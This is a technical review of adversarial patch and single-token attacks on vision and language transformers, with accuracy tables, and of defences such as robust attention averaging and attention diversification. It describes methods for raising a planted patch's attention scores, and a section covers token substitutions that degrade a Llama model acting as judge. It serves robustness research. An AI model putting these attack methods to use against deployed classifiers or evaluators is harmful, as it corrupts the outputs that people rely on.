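ViT, the standard vision transformer, often uses 16-by-16-pixel patches as its tokens, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 tokens plus CLS. Overwriting one patch replaces one token. The attacker has more freedom than in text because the pixels can take almost any values and don't have to match a vocabulary entry.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who can see inside the model and can set the pixels of one patch, at a fixed position, to anything. Harmful pixels are usually found by projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the classification loss. In the early and middle layers, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about a twentieth as large as the gradient through the values. The standard attack therefore works mainly through the values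 and does little to increase the attention the patch receives.

Their own attack, Attention-Fool, adds a second goal, which is to raise the patch's scores before softmax, where nothing saturates. For one head with $n$ queries, the quantity to raise is the average score

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{q_j \cdot k_*}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $k_*$ is the patch's key. The attack combines this quantity over all heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, which rewards a large gain in a few heads more than a small gain in all of them. A variant counts only the query at the CLS position. Because some heads have much longer queries and keys than others, the attack first rescales them to an average length of 1. Without this step, one large model kept about 80% accuracy under an attack that otherwise reduced it to 0.1%.

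Lovisotto and colleagues use the geometry of trained heads to explain how one key can score highly with nearly all the queries at once. The queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from the keys, so moving a key in that direction raises its score with every query. If the clusters overlapped, moving the key would bring it closer to some queries and further from others.

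They tested this in a simulation with random tokens, where the attacker could alter only the first token and had to make at least 95% of the queries give it a weight of 0.99 or more. The necessary change became smaller as the query and key matrices grew, as the vectors got longer, and as the average token moved further from zero. Trained models tend to have all three properties. In the first layer of ViT-B, the "base" size of ViT, the combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 61, compared with 0.8 before training. A large factor helps because the patch has to score about 9.9 higher than 196 other tokens with equal scores to get a weight of 0.99.

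### How much accuracy one patch costs

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 photographs, each with one attacked patch in the top left corner. DeiT is a version of ViT that is trained differently, and ResNet50 is a convolutional network. The patch covers 0.5% of the smaller images and 0.17% of the larger ones.

| Model | No attack | Standard attack | With the goal of drawing CLS attention |
|---|---|---|---|
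| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The standard attack already causes most of the drop in accuracy. Adding the attention goal helped a weaker version of the attack more. That version searches without momentum (a running average of past gradients), and the added goal lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. But a patch can draw attention without being designed to, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure how much of the drop is due to attention.

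ViT-B and DeiT-B have essentially the same architecture, so their training must account for much of the gap between them. The comparison with ResNet50 depends on where the patch is. When the patch was in the centre of the image, the standard attack reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 31.1%, while most of the transformers did about as badly as before. With the patch there, DeiT-B with larger images kept 45.9% accuracy even with the attention goal, although the patch covered a smaller share of its input.

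Attention-Fool helped much less when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. The success rate rose only from 42.7% to 43.6% for ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% for DeiT-B. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two goals. The replacement formula suggests that the patch's value may also matter. A patch that takes attention away from the rest of the image can spoil a correct answer whatever its value is, but it can produce a chosen label only if its value also points towards that label. The targeted attack is the closer comparison to the flip experiment, which counted only changes to the inserted token's label.

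### Restoring a single token

The best causal evidence comes from DETR, a model that finds objects in images. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a transformer then treats each vector as a token. There are at least 625 tokens, or 2,500 in the two higher-resolution versions. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in a corner and tried to make the model miss objects elsewhere in the image. They raised the attention scores of just one token in the first transformer layer.

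Because the convolutional network spreads the patch's effect over several tokens, the researchers could test whether the target token was responsible. They ran the clean image through the network and used its vector at the target position to replace the one in the attacked sequence, leaving the other attacked tokens unchanged. The table shows mean average precision, a detection score where higher is better, on 100 images.

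| DETR version | Clean image | Attention-Fool | Attention-Fool, one token restored | Standard attack | Standard attack, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 51.9 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
| R50, higher resolution | 54.3 | 7.3 | 52.9 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| R101, higher resolution | 56.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 | 34.7 | 35.7 |

Restoring one token removed nearly all the damage from Attention-Fool, so a single token among hundreds or thousands can ruin detection across a whole image. The same change removed little of the damage from the standard attack, which shows that a small patch can also do serious harm without relying on that token.

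The test doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of content. Lovisotto and colleagues describe it as replacing the key, but they restored the whole vector, from which the model computes both the key and the value. Restoring only the key while keeping the attacked value would show how much of the damage depends on the attention the token receives.

Another of their experiments partly fills this gap. They optimised patches only to raise the target token's scores, ignoring what the model detected. In the R101 version, these patches lowered the detection score to 2.1, as far as the combined attack did. With the smallest patches, of 48 by 48 pixels, this attack was no better than the standard one on the two R50 versions, but was still much stronger on the R101 versions. Raising one token's scores can therefore be enough to break a model, at least in some designs.

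In these attacks, the attacker creates the concentration, so they don't show that heads already close to one-hot on ordinary images are easier to attack. By the earlier arithmetic, a new token has a harder time taking over a head when another token already has a high score. A direct test would compare how concentrated each head is on clean images with how easily a patch captures it.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

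A second line of work compares types of model. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021), the attacker chooses the patch as well as its content. The attack picks the patch where the loss has the largest gradient, then changes its pixels in steps until the prediction is wrong. This first version of the study used 300 images. A later version, *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Akula and colleagues), repeated the comparison on 10,000 images, added newer models, and ranked the models differently.

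| Model | 2021 version: clean, attacked | Later version: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 88.7%, 13.6% | 85.0%, 59.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4%, 19.9% | 80.1%, 38.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7%, 49.5% | 82.1%, 54.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0%, 26.6% | 78.3%, 34.6% |

Under attack, ViT did worse than all three convolutional networks in the 2021 version but better than all three in the later one, which used a slightly different variant of ResNet-101. The later paper still concludes that vision transformers are much more sensitive than the best convolutional models. Some newer convolutional networks do score higher than ViT, up to 73.3%, but so does Swin, a transformer in which patches attend to one another only within small windows. Swin's largest version scored 73.4%, the highest accuracy in the comparison.

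The later paper doesn't explain the reversal. The attack may have worked less well on ViT the second time. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% with one patch in a fixed corner, which suggests that 59.5% is far from the worst case.

Neither version measures attention weights. The 2021 version does compare ViT with MLP-Mixer, which also splits an image into patches but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. One patch lowered MLP-Mixer's accuracy from 83.7% to 26.9%, and ViT's to 13.6%. Because MLP-Mixer's drop is also very large, cutting images into patches and mixing them may explain part of the fragility even without softmax attention.

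The size of the change matters too. When Joshi and colleagues allowed changes to five areas, each smaller than a token, the transformers did about as well as the ResNets, or better. They lost this advantage as the areas approached the size of a token. Transformers may be vulnerable to the replacement of whole tokens, but the embedding step, which turns pixels into a vector, could also explain the result by limiting the effect of partial changes.

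### One-word flips in a sentiment classifier

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, which it did with 92.7% accuracy. They then attacked it with HotFlip, which finds the token with the largest gradient and uses a linear estimate to choose a harmful replacement. Replacing one token changed the prediction for 31.7% of the sentences.

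So single-token flips happen even in BERT, which has 144 heads. However, Wang and colleagues didn't measure how concentrated the attention was, so the figure isn't evidence about concentrated attention. Some of the flips may not be mistakes, because HotFlip, as they describe it, doesn't require a replacement to keep the sentence's meaning. If "brilliant" becomes "dreadful", a classifier should change its answer.

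The flip rate was a side result of work whose main aim was to show that a model's gradients can be misleading. The researchers merged BERT with a small second network trained to have large gradients at the first word but almost no influence on the answer. The merged model matched the original's sentiment predictions 99% of the time. However, HotFlip now usually started by replacing the first word, and 31.4% of the sentences needed two replacements.

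Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers and still differ in their measured resistance to a one-token attack. The 31.7% is also a lower limit on the share of sentences that one replacement could flip, because HotFlip's linear estimate can miss harmful replacements where softmax is saturated.

### Substitutions in a language model acting as judge

Dhole (2025), in *Adversarial Lens*, uses Llama 3.1 8B to judge the quality of written arguments and measures how often it prefers the better of two. Dhole replaces a token in the argument with one predicted from an intermediate layer of the same model. A small trained adapter turns that layer's vectors into predictions over the vocabulary.

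In the main comparison, on 75 test examples, these alterations lowered the judge's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.34, a drop of about six examples. After fine-tuning on the task, the judge scored 0.60 on the original arguments and 0.57 on the altered ones, a drop of about two examples. With so few test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.06, so the second drop in particular could easily be chance.

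Dhole also replaced single tokens at six positions with tokens from six layers. Accuracy across the 36 combinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.48, and in several it was higher than with the unaltered arguments. This suggests that an arbitrary plausible token has no reliable effect on the judge. The method doesn't search for the most harmful token, so these results don't show what effect that token would have.

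The paper calls its method attention-based because of where the replacement tokens come from. It doesn't measure how much attention any token receives, so its results don't directly show whether concentrated attention makes a model fragile.

### Averages that discount outlying values

Some defences change how a head combines the values and leave its attention weights as they are. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that an attention head's output is a weighted average, and that this average is the vector $z$ that minimises

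$$\sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z \rVert^2$$

Squaring the distance gives a value far from the rest a strong pull on the result. Statisticians deal with outliers by using a penalty that grows more slowly, and Hou and colleagues do the same. In their most effective version for BERT, the penalty stops growing at a distance $\gamma$. The model starts with the ordinary output and then repeats the update

$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j - z \rVert} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right)$$

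The factor $w_j$ is large for values close to the current output and zero for values more than $\gamma$ away from it. By default, the model makes three updates with $\gamma = 4$.

The ten-token vote, in which nine tokens vote +1 and a new token votes −1, shows when this helps. The table compares ordinary attention with the result after three updates, for different weights on the new token.

| Weight of the new token | Ordinary output | Output after three updates |
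|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.85 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

If the new token has less than half the attention, its value looks like the outlier and the updates nearly remove it. If it has more than half, the output starts closer to the new token and the nine original tokens become the outliers, so the method strengthens the wrong answer. The method can protect a head that spreads its attention, but in this example it can't correct a head that already puts most of its attention on the attacker's token.

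The method made several text models considerably harder to attack. Hou and colleagues tested BERT on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, against TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones until the prediction changes. The method raised BERT's accuracy under this attack from 19.7% to 39.2% with no further training. Accuracy on the original articles fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and the time per prediction rose from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds. Training BERT on attacked examples instead gave 42.1% accuracy under attack, and using both methods together gave 56.8%. On longer film reviews, the method alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 11.8% to 22.1%.

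TextFooler can change many words in one text, so these numbers aren't single-token flip rates. Hou and colleagues argue that attacked words have values unusually far from the original output, but this concerns values, not attention weights. If the method works in BERT as it does in the vote, its success suggests that the attacked words often held less than half of a head's attention. The damage would then have come from several moderate contributions rather than one dominant token.

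### Spreading attention over more patches

Another approach changes the attention patterns. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) use the term token overfocusing for cases where nearly all positions attend to the same few patches. Adding noise to an image could change which patches received this attention in the last layer of FAN, a vision transformer built for robustness. They propose two remedies and train models from scratch with them.

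The first remedy, token-aware average pooling, mixes each token with its neighbours before attention. A small predictor sets how far apart the neighbours should be and can also leave a token unmixed. If the pooling averages nine patches equally, a head that puts all its weight on one token receives the average of nine patches, and a replaced patch supplies only a ninth of it. But the replaced patch also contributes to nine tokens, so pooling helps less when a head attends to several of them.

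The second remedy, the attention diversification loss, penalises positions for having similar attention patterns. For each position, it computes the cosine similarity between that position's attention weights and the average over all positions, after setting very small weights to zero. The similarity is 1 if all 196 positions attend only to the same patch and 1/14 (about 0.07) if each attends only to itself, even though attention is one-hot in both cases. The loss therefore discourages positions from attending to the same token but allows each of them to attend to a single token. In models trained with this loss alone, positions learned to attend mostly to themselves.

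| Version of FAN | Accuracy on clean images | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| With pooling | 84.3% | 44.9 |
| With the diversification loss | 84.0% | 44.4 |
| With both | 84.3% | 43.7 |

Together, the two remedies increase the model's size from 50.4 million to 50.7 million parameters and its computation by about 1%. The choice of pooling affects clean accuracy, which fell to 82.7% with a fixed average over five-by-five patches.

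These experiments come closer to a causal test than most because they change the attention patterns and then measure robustness. Guo and colleagues also found that pooling lowered the error by 1.1 in the middle and deep layers, where overfocusing is severe, and by 0.4 in the first 30% of layers. But there are more than twice as many middle and deep layers, so the gain per layer was about the same, and the comparison is weak evidence that overfocusing was the cause.

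Their corruption tests apply noise, blur and similar changes to the whole image, so they don't measure how much harm one replaced patch can do. The drop in average similarity between heads, from 0.63 to 0.27, may be the most relevant finding for single-token flips, because one patch should be less able to dominate several heads at once if they read different patches. However, in a classifier that reads its answer from CLS, the CLS row is only one of many rows in the loss, so it can stay close to one-hot while adding little to the loss.

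The later study by Joshi and colleagues tested a design change against patch attacks by training versions of Swin with different shifts, which they describe as the overlap between neighbouring patches. (In Swin, the shift moves the windows within which patches attend to one another.) With full-size patches, accuracy under attack was 33.5% with no shift, 36.2% with a shift of 1, 42.5% with 2 and 38.1% with 3. Connecting the windows seems to help, and clean accuracy also rose slightly, but a larger shift wasn't always better. Without measurements of the attention weights, it's unclear whether the connected models relied less on any one patch.

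### A smoother softmax can still be one-hot

JaSMin, the penalty from Yudin and colleagues, holds down their bound on the softmax Jacobian. Since that bound is low for both even and nearly one-hot attention, a head can satisfy the penalty by spreading its attention or by giving nearly all of it to one token. If one of 196 tokens has weight $x$ and the other 195 share the rest equally, the bound is

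$$\frac{196}{195}\, x(1 - x)$$

which is highest at $x = 0.5$. A penalty that follows this bound pushes a head with less than half its attention on one token towards an even spread. It pushes a head that is already past one half towards one-hot attention. In the unanimous vote, one half was also the weight at which a single opposing token could reverse the output, so in the heads where one token is already dominant, the penalty favours making it more so.
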